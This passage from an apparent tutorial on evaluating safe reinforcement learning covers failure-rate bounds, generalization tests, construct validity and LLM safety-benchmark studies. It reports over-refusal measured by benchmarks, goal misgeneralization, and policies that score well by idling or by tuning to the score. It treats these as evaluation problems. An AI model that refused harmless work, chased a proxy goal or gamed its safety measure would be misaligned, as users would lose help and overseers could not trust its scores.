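In the warehouse example, w_max is 1.98. A thousand clean shifts, half of them from the blind corner, put the failure rate below 0.59%, compared with 0.30% for a thousand clean ordinary shifts. The bound is looser because the search, though excellent at finding collisions at the corner, tested everywhere else only about half as often as ordinary shifts would. If it had tested only the corner, w_max would be infinite and there would be no bound. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also distinguishes looking for individual failures from certifying safety, and develops an importance-sampling estimate with a guarantee that holds for a limited number of tests.

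Researchers can make an unsuccessful search more informative by first trying the search method on policies with known faults. If it finds 19 out of 20 faults of a certain kind, then finding none in a new policy is good evidence against faults of that kind. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running a random test alongside the search, which at most doubles the resources needed. Researchers can then use the random episodes to bound the failure rate and fix the failures that the search finds. But retraining to fix a failure creates a new policy, so the count of clean episodes restarts from zero.

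## Testing whether safety carries over to other environments

A failure rate measures how often a system fails under the conditions in which researchers tested it. If a buyer of the warehouse robot has a building with narrower aisles and a floor that is sometimes wet, running more shifts in the original simulator won't show how often the robot would fail there.

A claim about other environments depends more on the number of environments tested than on the number of episodes. Suppose researchers test the robot for 10,000 shifts in each of nine warehouses, picked at random from all those that might buy it, and it is safe in every one. By the formula for clean records, with n = 9, up to 28% of warehouses could still be unsafe. Researchers rarely have a random sample of environments, so they have to argue that the ones they tested resemble the others in the respects that matter. To do that, they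 need a list of the ways environments can differ.

| What changes | Warehouse example | How a safe policy could become unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Narrower aisles, more blind corners | The robot meets people at shorter distances |
| Hazard density | Thirty workers instead of five | Steering around one person leads into another |
| Dynamics | Wet floor, heavier load | Braking takes longer |
| Body | A longer model of the robot | It clips corners that the short one cleared |
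| Sensors | A dirty or lower camera | It detects people late |
| Episode length | Eight hours instead of ten minutes | It reaches situations that never arose in training |
| Task | Collecting parcels as well as delivering them | It often reverses, which it seldom did before |
| Simulator or real machine | The first day on a real floor | Several of these change at once, by unknown amounts |

The agent cannot directly observe some of these changes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) calls friction, gravity and the distribution of mass "hidden parameters", because a robot can infer them only from how it moves. For example, a robot may infer that the floor is slippery when it tries to stop and slides.

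### Two versions of one task

Even two simulators of what looks like the same task can lead to different conclusions. Hopper is a standard task in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop forward without falling over. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared its two common versions, from the test collections OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control Suite, which use the same physics engine. The DeepMind robot has an extra torso joint, and its reward at each step is always between 0 and 1. The episode ends in Gym when the robot topples, but in the DeepMind version the robot can lie on the ground without reward until step 1,000.

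Voelcker and colleagues trained three algorithms on both the Gym and DeepMind versions, with 30 training runs each. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts how the environment will respond. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM did at least as well as SAC. On the DeepMind version, they earned no reward, while SAC earned some. The rule for ending episodes explains only part of this difference. When the researchers removed it from the Gym version, MBPO struggled, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before.

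A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, has no reward and is designed to learn behaviors that are easy to tell apart. The original DIAYN paper reported a variety of dynamic movements on the Gym version. On the DeepMind version, the robot went straight into one of several static poses and stayed there. Static poses are easy to tell apart, and the DeepMind version didn't end the episode when the robot lay down.

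Voelcker and colleagues retrained every algorithm on every version, so these results apply to training methods. Someone who downloads a trained network needs to test that same network in the new environment without retraining it. The study measured return, so it doesn't show how much cost would change. But the rule for ending episodes could easily affect cost too, since total cost depends on episode length.

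### From one patient to nine others

The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues tests trained policies on simulated patients they were not trained on. The simulator builds on a family of glucose models that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted for simulated trials. It contains ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, each of whom can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. The three age groups and three forms of diabetes and treatment give nine cohorts.

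In each cohort, eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms trained on patient 1 alone. Each algorithm had three training runs, and each run lasted five million five-minute steps, or about 17,000 simulated days. The trained policies then treated the cohort's other nine patients without further training. Patients differ in weight, how quickly they absorb food, and how strongly insulin lowers their glucose, and the policy cannot observe these traits directly.

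Five of the eight algorithms appeared in earlier sections. Of the other three, RCPO subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, while PCPO and CUP correct policy updates that would break the constraint. All eight trained on a cost function with a limit of 100, but the evaluation uses the clinical measures described earlier, with targets of more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5.

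| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
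| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven algorithms meet both targets on the training patient, but none meets either target on unseen patients. Time in range for those seven falls by an average of 10.4 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day.

PCPO is the only algorithm whose glucose control does not get worse on new patients. It controls glucose badly in everyone, including the patient it trained on, so its control had little room to get worse. A small gap between training and test conditions is therefore not evidence of safety unless the results themselves are also acceptable.

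The results behind these averages vary by type of diabetes. On unseen patients, 5 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and type meet both targets. CPO does so for both types with a pump, but no algorithm does so for all three types. On unseen patients, the seven better algorithms also have more events of low glucose (6% to 21%), which is more dangerous, than of high glucose (0.1% to 5.4%) in every type of diabetes. A policy would produce this pattern if it gave doses suited to patient 1 to people who are more sensitive to insulin.

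Kwon and colleagues tested the policies in seven-day episodes on both the training patient and new patients, so episode length doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of scores. Training episodes lasted only one day, though, so the longer tests may have lowered both sets. One-day tests of the same policies could show whether they did.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that patient 1 is easier to treat than the others. Researchers could test this by training on each of the ten patients in turn and checking whether the training patient always does best. There is some evidence against this explanation. With a runtime safety component added, CPO kept unseen type 2 patients with a pump in range about 95% of the time, so those patients can be controlled well. Unseen patients are badly controlled under either explanation, but the remedy differs, because policies that fit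 one patient too closely need more varied training, while difficult patients need better control.

Training on a single patient is also an unusually severe test. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients is scarce in practice. Policies trained on twenty patients might do much better on a twenty-first, but the experiment did not test this.

### Good rankings and unsafe policies

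Researchers often defend simulated tasks by saying that they exist only to compare methods. Voelcker and colleagues describe benchmarks similarly. An engineer designing a controller for a particular robot needs a simulator that matches the robot, but a benchmark only has to show which training method works better. On this view, it wouldn't matter that every diabetes policy gets worse with new patients, as long as the best ones remain the best.

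By time in range, they do. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks and n is the number of algorithms. Only two pairs of adjacent algorithms swap ranks between the training patient and the unseen ones, FOCOPS with CPO and RCPO with TRPO-Lagrangian. Each of these four algorithms moves by one rank, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/504, or about 0.95. Without PCPO, which is last in both rankings by a wide margin, ρ is 0.93.

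The figures for patient 1 were therefore enough to choose an algorithm well, but anyone who concluded from them that the algorithm keeps patients within the targets would have been wrong about all seven. A ranking can't reveal this error, because it stays the same if every policy gets worse by the same amount.

The rankings also agree less closely than the 0.95 figure implies. By risk index, their agreement is 0.71, or 0.57 without PCPO, and FOCOPS falls from second place to fifth. Both columns of the table also describe the same trained policies. If CUP happened to have three good training runs, it would look good on patient 1 and on the other patients, and the rankings would agree even if CUP were no better as a method. The top seven algorithms are only 3.6 points apart on unseen patients, while the standard deviation for CUP, which ranks first, is 4.9. Testing whether results on patient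 1 rank methods reliably would require new training runs for the second ranking.

On Hopper, with retraining, the ranking changed when the environment did. Researchers therefore have to check on each benchmark whether the ranking carries over. A paper that relies on the ranking should limit its conclusion to a comparison, such as "CUP had the highest time in range of eight algorithms," because a ranking does not show that "CUP learns safe policies."

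### Graded changes and a real robot

Testing in conditions that differ from training to varying degrees shows where safety begins to fail. Cinun and Hu (2026) did this in *SAFTER* with a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about 70 centimeters long. The robot learned to cross five maps, each 15 meters square and containing round pillars, using a laser scanner with a range of 5 meters. The new method, SAFTER, and most of the methods it was compared with include a component that corrects unsafe commands.

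Cinun and Hu tested each policy 500 times on each of three new maps, counting an attempt as a failure if the robot hit something or fell over. The map with the smallest change kept the pillars in rows but added more of them and swapped the start and goal areas. The second had narrower passages between the rows. The third had pillars of different sizes, a square obstacle and even tighter gaps. Cinun and Hu also ran 30 trials on each of two real courses, but for these they report only how often the robot reached its goal.

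| Method | Failures, training maps | Failures, small change | Failures, medium change | Failures, large change | Goal reached, real course 1 | Goal reached, real course 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 0.3% | 1.2% | 11.4% | 38.6% | 73% | 77% |
| CBF-CF | 8.0% | 31.0% | 51.6% | 66.2% | 57% | 17% |
| SEA-Nav | 8.8% | 6.2% | 49.4% | 100% | 57% | 13% |
| CBF-RL | 9.3% | 25.2% | 36.6% | 53.6% | 63% | 0% |

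On the training maps, the three older methods look equally safe, with failure rates between 8% and 9.3%. On the last map, their rates range from 54% to 100%. SEA-Nav improved slightly with the small change, which might have encouraged someone to trust it elsewhere, but it failed in every attempt on the last map. It went from third place to last among the seven methods compared. SAFTER did much better than these three, but it still failed in more than a third of attempts on the last map.

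Tuning on easy conditions can also lead a developer to choose a setting that does worse in harder ones. Cinun and Hu normally penalize the policy during training when its commands need correcting. Without this penalty, SAFTER's success rate fell from 98.8% to 95.6% on the map with the smallest change, but rose from 61.4% to 76.2% on the hardest map.

With SAFTER, the real robot reached its goal less often than the simulated one did on the first two new maps. Cinun and Hu don't say that the real courses match any simulated map, so the difference could come from the layout, the machine or both. With only 30 trials, a success rate of 73% is also consistent with a true rate between about 56% and 86%. SAFTER did best on real floors, as the simulated results suggested it would, but those results gave little indication that CBF-RL would succeed in 19 of 30 trials on one course and in none on the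 other.

To isolate the effect of the hardware, researchers can rebuild the real course in the simulator, run the same policy from the same starting points, and compare how often the robot collides. If the simulated robot collides in 5% of attempts and the real one in 25%, the layout can't be responsible for the difference. Cinun and Hu list some likely causes when discussing the limits of their safety theorem: the legs may not follow commands exactly, the scanner may be noisy, and obstacles may move or be hidden from view. Researchers can then add each of these to the simulator to see which reproduces the real collisions. They should also record every collision on the real course, because a success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that runs into a person from one that stops safely short of its goal.

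Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, tested safety in more crowded environments. They trained groups of three simulated robots or drones among a few obstacles, then raised the number of agents or obstacles to as many as 21 on a map of the same size. As the number of agents grew, the other methods they tested became unsafe. Their method, in which a fixed mathematical controller carries out the learned plan, kept nearly all agents safe.

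Their safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe throughout an episode, which understates the difference between crowded and uncrowded maps. If 99% of agents stay safe, an episode with three agents has 0.03 unsafe ones on average, while an episode with 21 has 0.21, seven times as many. When the number of agents varies, researchers should also report the share of episodes without any accident.

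### Keeping the skill but not the goal

The policies described so far got worse at their task in new conditions, but a policy can also remain skillful and pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

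Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward throughout training, so no number of tests with the coin in its usual place could have shown which one the agent had learned. The same can happen with a safety cost. If every simulated worker wears a yellow vest, a robot that brakes for people and a robot that brakes for yellow vests get the same cost score, but only the first would brake for a visitor in a gray coat.

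More varied training helps only if it includes enough situations in which the two goals lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found that agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds could still learn the wrong goal when such situations were rare. Training that sought out grid worlds with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return and the agent's return, was more robust, though it didn't always remove the problem. Designing a good test therefore involves thinking of wrong rules that would also explain a low cost, then building situations in which those rules and the intended one lead to different actions.

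### Designing the test

A random split of environments into training and test sets is a weak test of extrapolation, because a program that generates floor plans may put near-copies of the training plans in the test set. Holding out a whole family of environments is better, for example by training on straight aisles and testing on curved ones. In the diabetes study, every test patient came from the same age group as the training patient. Training on adults and testing on children would be a stronger test, though a failure would be less surprising.

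Researchers should vary one factor at a time, in steps, until the policy fails. The new maps in the SAFTER experiments each changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether SEA-Nav failed because of the square obstacle, the pillar sizes or the tighter gaps. Varying one factor at a time also takes far fewer tests. For the eight factors in the table at the start of this section, with three levels each, it takes 17 test conditions, including the baseline, while testing every combination would take 6,561. However, it misses interactions between factors. For example, a robot may cope with a wet floor or a blind corner alone but not with both together. Researchers can therefore also test the combinations that seem most dangerous, plus some chosen at random.

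Kwon and colleagues varied one factor, the share of recommendations that patients follow. They lowered it from 100% to 75% and then 50%, with their runtime safety component switched on. Time in range fell from 84% to 82% and 81% for PPO-Lagrangian, and from 86% to 79% and 77% for CRPO. These figures are somewhat optimistic because, at each level, Kwon and colleagues report the strength of the safety component that gave the best result. A clinic would have to choose the strength before knowing how often its patients would follow recommendations. Once researchers use an environment to choose settings, it is part of training, so they need other environments for the final test.

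They should also set the pass threshold before testing. For most adults with diabetes, clinicians commonly aim for more than 70% of time in range. The seven better algorithms would meet that target on unseen patients, with averages between 74% and 78%, although all seven would miss the target for the risk index. A threshold of 80% is also defensible, and all seven would fail it, so a researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can report either success or failure. The threshold should apply to each environment as well as to the average, because an average can hide a badly treated patient.

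Finally, the claim should state the range of conditions tested. For the warehouse robot, it might read: "In simulation, policies trained with this method averaged fewer than 10 time steps of contact per shift in every tested warehouse with aisles at least 1.5 meters wide, up to 12 workers and a floor friction coefficient of at least 0.5. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, average contact rose to 31 time steps." The result at 0.4 makes the method look worse, but it is the most useful part of the claim for a buyer whose loading bay is wet every winter, because water reduces floor friction.

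## Ruling out other explanations for a good safety score

A policy can get a good safety score in every environment researchers try without having learned to avoid harm. If the warehouse robot rarely touches people only because it drives too badly to reach the aisles where they work, better steering might make it dangerous.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations, for a similar problem in psychology. A test score depends partly on the property the tester wants to measure and partly on the method. A questionnaire about anxiety, for example, may also measure how readily people agree with statements. Nobody can separate the two influences with only one property and one method, so the matrix requires at least two properties, each measured by at least two methods.

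The examples they took from earlier research were discouraging. One study measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with two devices, an obstruction box and an activity wheel. Hunger scores from the two devices had a correlation of 0.48. But hunger and thirst scores from the wheel had a correlation of 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.83 between repeated hunger tests in the wheel. The wheel scores apparently depended mostly on something about the wheel, perhaps how much each animal tended to run. A simulator could affect scores for safety and skill in the same way.

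Campbell and Fiske read the matrix by four criteria:

1. Different measures of the same property should have a correlation clearly above zero.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither a property nor a method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same method.
4. The properties should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

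Meeting the first criterion is convergent evidence, and meeting the other three is discriminant evidence. Real tests often fail these criteria. In a classic case from 1936, three parts of a test of social intelligence had correlations of only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness. The scores therefore gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. A safety score would fail in the same way if it only reflected how well a robot drives.

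### An invented matrix for the warehouse robot

Suppose researchers want to measure harm avoidance and task skill in 40 trained policies. The simulator measures skill by return and harm avoidance by cost, with the sign reversed so that higher is safer. People who cannot see these scores then watch recordings of each policy and rate it on both properties. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Avoiding harm, simulator | Task skill, simulator | Avoiding harm, raters | Task skill, raters |
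|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm, simulator | (0.90) | | | |
| Task skill, simulator | −0.40 | (0.95) | | |
| Avoiding harm, raters | 0.55 | 0.10 | (0.75) | |
| Task skill, raters | −0.15 | 0.70 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which describe how closely a measure's results agree when researchers repeat it with new episodes or raters.

The two measures of harm avoidance have a correlation of 0.55, and the two measures of skill have a correlation of 0.70. Both are well above the correlations between measures with nothing in common, which are −0.15 and 0.10. The third criterion is not met, because the raters' safety ratings correlate more strongly with their own skill ratings (0.60) than with the simulator's safety score (0.55). The fourth is not met either, because skill and safety are positively correlated in the raters' judgments but negatively correlated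 in the simulator, where robots that deliver more parcels also touch more people.

One likely cause is a halo effect, in which raters assume that a robot that works smoothly is also safe. Campbell and Fiske mention an early example in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality had an implausibly high correlation of 0.63. But the matrix doesn't show whether the raters or the simulator is wrong, because skilled robots may in fact be safer and the simulator may be counting harmless contacts. A third measure, such as peak contact force, would help to decide.

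Random error in the measurements also lowers correlations. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, criticize the original matrix for ignoring this and for offering no formal statistical tests. Their version uses several indicators of each property under each method, estimates the correlations without the random error, and tests each criterion statistically. A simpler correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

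corrected r = r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The correlation between the two safety measures rises from 0.55 to 0.67, but the correlation between the raters' two judgments rises from 0.60 to 0.77. Random error therefore doesn't explain the raters' failure on the third criterion.

Agreement between measures is convincing only if the measures are independent. In a study of trainee clinical psychologists that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, staff and teammates agreed well about who was assertive (a correlation of 0.71), while teammates and the trainees themselves agreed less (0.46). One reason was that the staff could see the teammates' ratings before making their own. Similarly, raters who can see a robot's cost counter would agree with the simulator because they had seen its count.

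### Correlations across policies or methods

The matrix above compares 40 policies. Comparing methods instead, using each method's average over its training runs, might give different results. Suppose one method produces slow robots and another produces fast ones. Cost and safety ratings could then correlate strongly across methods because both vary with speed, even if they don't identify the same policy as the dangerous one among a method's five.

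A claim about a training method needs agreement across methods, but few comparisons include enough of them to measure it. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r across n independent cases comes from

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

With eight algorithms, as in CRAX, a correlation of 0.55 between the two safety measures has a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.90, so the measures could agree closely or not at all. Narrowing the interval to about 0.2 on either side would take around 50 methods. With 40 independent policies, the interval would be 0.29 to 0.74, but if the policies come from five training runs of each of eight methods, they are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

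Campbell and Fiske also warn that correlations shrink when the cases differ little, which is a particular problem for methods that push cost toward a limit. If every policy has an average cost between 24.8 and 25.2, the differences are mostly noise and will not correlate with anything, however good the cost score is. Including policies trained with other limits, or with none, restores the variation. But adding a few disastrous policies inflates the correlation, because almost any measure can separate them from the rest. The correlation will then be high even if the measures disagree about every policy that anyone might use.

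### Five rival explanations and their controls

A matrix can show that a safety score behaves like a measure of something else. To find out why a particular policy has a good safety score, researchers need experiments whose results would differ depending on whether real caution or the rival explanation is responsible.

| Rival explanation | In the warehouse | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Inactivity | The robot stays parked most of the time | A do-nothing policy, and a comparison of costs at equal return |
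| Incompetence | The robot tries to work but never gets near people | Episodes that start near people, and an equally unskilled policy trained without costs |
| Easy environment | People always step aside | A policy trained on reward alone |
| General skill | The robot avoids people only because collisions slow it down | Situations in which harming someone saves time |
| Tuning to the score | The robot avoids only the contacts that the simulator counts | A measure of harm that played no part in training or tuning |

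A robot may get a good safety score because it does very little. Testing a policy that does nothing takes almost no effort and shows how safe a robot can be through inactivity alone. Researchers should measure this policy's safety violations instead of assuming there are none, because a parked robot may block a fire exit.

Comparing costs at equal return is a stronger control. Suppose method A has a return of 25 and a cost of 20, while method B has a return of 10 and a cost of 8. Method B looks safer. But a robot that used A's policy on 40% of shifts, chosen at random, and stayed parked on the others would also average a return of 10 and a cost of 8. If parking earns nothing and costs nothing, B is better than this mixture only if

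cost of B < cost of A × (return of B / return of A)

Tetteh and Fleming trained low-return CPO policies on PointGoal1 that fail this test. These policies had a mean cost of 19 and a return of 2.9. Using the same study's TRPO-Lagrangian policies in 11% of episodes and standing still in the rest would give the same return at a cost of about 5.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that the optimal policy under a limit on average cost can mix occasional catastrophic behavior with frequent excessive caution. Their method takes the cost budget as an input, so researchers can test one trained policy at many budgets. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals, the policy's return rose as the budget increased. Given such a curve for each of two methods, a reader can compare their costs at any return that both can reach.

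Another check is to compare returns at equal cost. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of safety tasks with image observations, PPO-Lagrangian kept close to the cost limits but often had the lowest reward, much as it did on some CRAX tasks. PPO-PID also met the limits and usually outperformed the other methods, so the limits alone don't explain PPO-Lagrangian's low reward.

An easier safeguard is to exclude idle policies from the rankings. In their main results, Wagner and colleagues count a method as the safest only if its reward is positive, and as the most rewarding only if at least half of its episodes have no violations. However, an agent that accomplishes very little could still earn a positive reward.

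An **incompetent** robot tries to work but fails before it reaches anything dangerous, so its safety cost may rise as soon as someone improves its driving. Researchers can test for this by starting some episodes in a busy aisle, where the robot faces hazards even if it drives badly. They can also train a policy on reward alone, save copies during training, and compare the supposedly safe policy with a copy that has the same return. If that copy's safety cost is just as low, the safety training may have contributed nothing.

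Incompetence can also increase harm. When Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents on reward alone, side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents became faster and better at their tasks but no safer. A clumsy agent does damage when fragile things surround it, as in that game, but may do none when the hazards are far away.

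**Easy environment.** A policy trained on reward alone, with the same network and the same amount of training, shows how dangerous the task is for an agent that ignores cost. Ordinary PPO stayed below the cost limit on a quarter of the easiest CRAX tasks, so a low cost on those tasks is weak evidence that a safety method works. A low cost is stronger evidence on the running tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes results for four standard unconstrained algorithms on four of these tasks. Their average costs ranged from 448 to 960, so a policy with a cost below 25 must be behaving very differently. The running tasks are still a poor test of caution in general, because a robot can meet a speed limit just by slowing down.

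**General skill.** Collisions delay deliveries, so a robot that drives well may avoid people even if its training never penalized contact. This helps as long as the safe route is also the fast one, but if cutting through a group of packers saves thirty seconds, training only for speed rewards the robot for doing it. Wainwright and Eckersley note that the best policy for earning reward sometimes happens to avoid disruption, but they call this far from typical. Test episodes should therefore include shortcuts that endanger people.

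Researchers can also remove the effect of skill statistically. The partial correlation between measures 1 and 2, with measure 3 held constant, is

r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

In the invented matrix, holding the raters' skill judgments constant raises the correlation between the two safety measures from 0.55 to 0.81. The raters and the simulator therefore agree well about safety among robots that the raters consider equally skilled. If the correlation had fallen to zero, skill might have explained all of the original correlation between the two measures.

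**Tuning to the score.** A policy can do well on the measure it was trained on without meeting the requirement behind that measure. Li and colleagues' policies, for example, met a learned cost limit but exceeded the true one. Detecting this requires a separate measure, which in that case was the true cost.

Sometimes the rules of the test produce the score directly. Some methods in *OmniSafe* end a training episode as soon as its cost exceeds the limit, and several of them have an average cost of exactly 25.00. This figure is weak evidence of caution, because a robot that reached a cost of 25 after 200 of 1,000 steps would reach 125 if it continued at the same rate. Researchers can check for this by letting test episodes continue past the limit, or by reporting both the cost per step and the episode length.

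These controls cannot exclude every alternative explanation. Campbell and Fiske compare the task to proving that some object doesn't exist, since researchers can show only that a measure differs from the other measures they tried. A paper should therefore name the explanations it tested. It can report that "the cost was lower than that of any mixture of the baseline with a parked robot," which readers can check, rather than that "the robot has learned caution," which leaves other explanations open.

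### Two studies of language model benchmarks

The largest studies of this kind concern language models, because researchers can run the same tests on dozens of existing models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They first gave each model a capabilities score, using principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of twelve knowledge and reasoning tests that varied most from model to model. For the 26 models trained to chat or follow instructions, this score captured about 71% of the variation on those tests. They then correlated the capabilities score with the models' results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

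| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
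| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore improve many "safety" scores just by training a larger model, which they call safetywashing. They recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, because they found that verbal arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would have a high correlation.

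Small differences in scoring can matter a lot. For example, two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, differ in how closely they track accuracy itself. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model can get a better score without being better calibrated. A robot's total cost can similarly reflect both caution and skill if skilled robots finish sooner and spend less time near people.

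If a benchmark correlates highly with capability, a better score alone isn't enough to tell whether a safety technique worked or the model simply became more capable. The benchmark may still be valid. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, so a good measure of accidents should correlate with capability to some extent. A low correlation isn't proof that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that measured only noise would also have one.

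Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's criteria in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, then excluded eight. On four of these, the best models scored almost the same as the middling ones, and on the other four, the rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format. The researchers labeled each of the remaining 48 benchmarks, for example as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal", and examined how similarly each pair ranked the models.

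Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but often agreed just as well with capability benchmarks under other labels. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and many of the correlations for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were near zero or negative. Choosing a different "bias" test could therefore change which model looked least biased.

A shared answer format sometimes predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues estimated both effects among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using each benchmark's label as its subject. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for the label. When they distinguished only between tests graded by another language model and all other tests, format had a coefficient of 0.526 and the label had no positive effect. As with the activity wheel, tests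 can agree because they share a method, in this case a style of grading.

BBQ, a widely used bias test with questions about social groups, seems to measure something other than bias. For example, a model might be told only that Maria and John go to the gym, then asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Ren and colleagues had found that the correlation between BBQ scores and capability was −0.37 for ambiguous questions but 0.77 for questions with enough information to answer.

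The separation was much clearer between refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether it also declines harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues also predicted individual answers, using either one underlying trait for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate trait for each. Separate traits improved predictions most when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal benchmark. This may be partly because a single trait in their model cannot represent an inverse relationship, so the result doesn't rule out one general tendency to refuse that helps on one test and hurts on the other. Using both tests is useful in either case because a model that refuses everything passes the first and fails the second, just as a robot that stays parked can score well on safety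 but earns little return.

These studies tested language models, so they don't show how far cost scores for simulated robots reflect skill or the design of the simulator. Their findings apply to control tasks only by analogy. Control tasks have no multiple-choice format, but many share a physics engine, similar sensors and a cost that adds up over time steps. For example, Tomilin and colleagues adapted the navigation and speed-limit tasks in CRAX from Safety-Gymnasium, and both benchmarks use the MuJoCo physics engine. A low cost in both is weaker evidence than a low cost in two independently designed simulators, and much weaker than a low cost in both a simulator and a real-world test.

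### Safety as a composite

The main objection to this approach is that measures of safety may have no reason to correlate with each other. Desai and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up ratings of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color. When a baby has poor color but a normal heart rate, nobody concludes that either measurement is bad, because the score summarizes separate facts that matter for the same decision.

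Psychologists usually understand anxiety differently, as a single condition that causes both sweating and worried answers on a questionnaire, so these signs should rise and fall together. Safety in a warehouse is more like the Apgar score. Whether a robot hits people depends on its sensors and brakes, whether it drops parcels depends on its gripper, and whether it blocks the fire exit depends on where it parks. A robot could do very well on one of these and very badly on another. Campbell and Fiske allowed for such cases, writing that when two measures fail to converge, one or both may be bad, or the trait may be "not a functional unity".

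*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, argues that safety is not a single concept. It criticizes one well-known benchmark for reporting one rate of successful attacks across very different kinds of harm. It also describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem, in which test prompts stand in for a broad idea of safety and a numerical score then stands in for the responses to those prompts. Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity.

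If safety is a composite, researchers should check whether measures of the same hazard agree. Suppose they measure collisions by contact force and by raters' judgments, and dropped parcels by a floor sensor and by a count from video. The two collision measures correlate at 0.70, the two parcel measures correlate at 0.60, and each collision measure correlates with each parcel measure at 0.05. Both hazards easily pass Campbell and Fiske's first three criteria. But researchers who labeled all four measures "safety" would find an average correlation of 0.25 and might conclude that the measures were poor. This could explain some of the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found.

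However, the objection doesn't account for all of their findings. Treating safety as a composite explains why two tests of different hazards disagree, but not why tests graded in the same style agree more than tests of the same subject. So method effects are still a problem even if safety has many parts, and researchers still need to measure each hazard in at least two ways.

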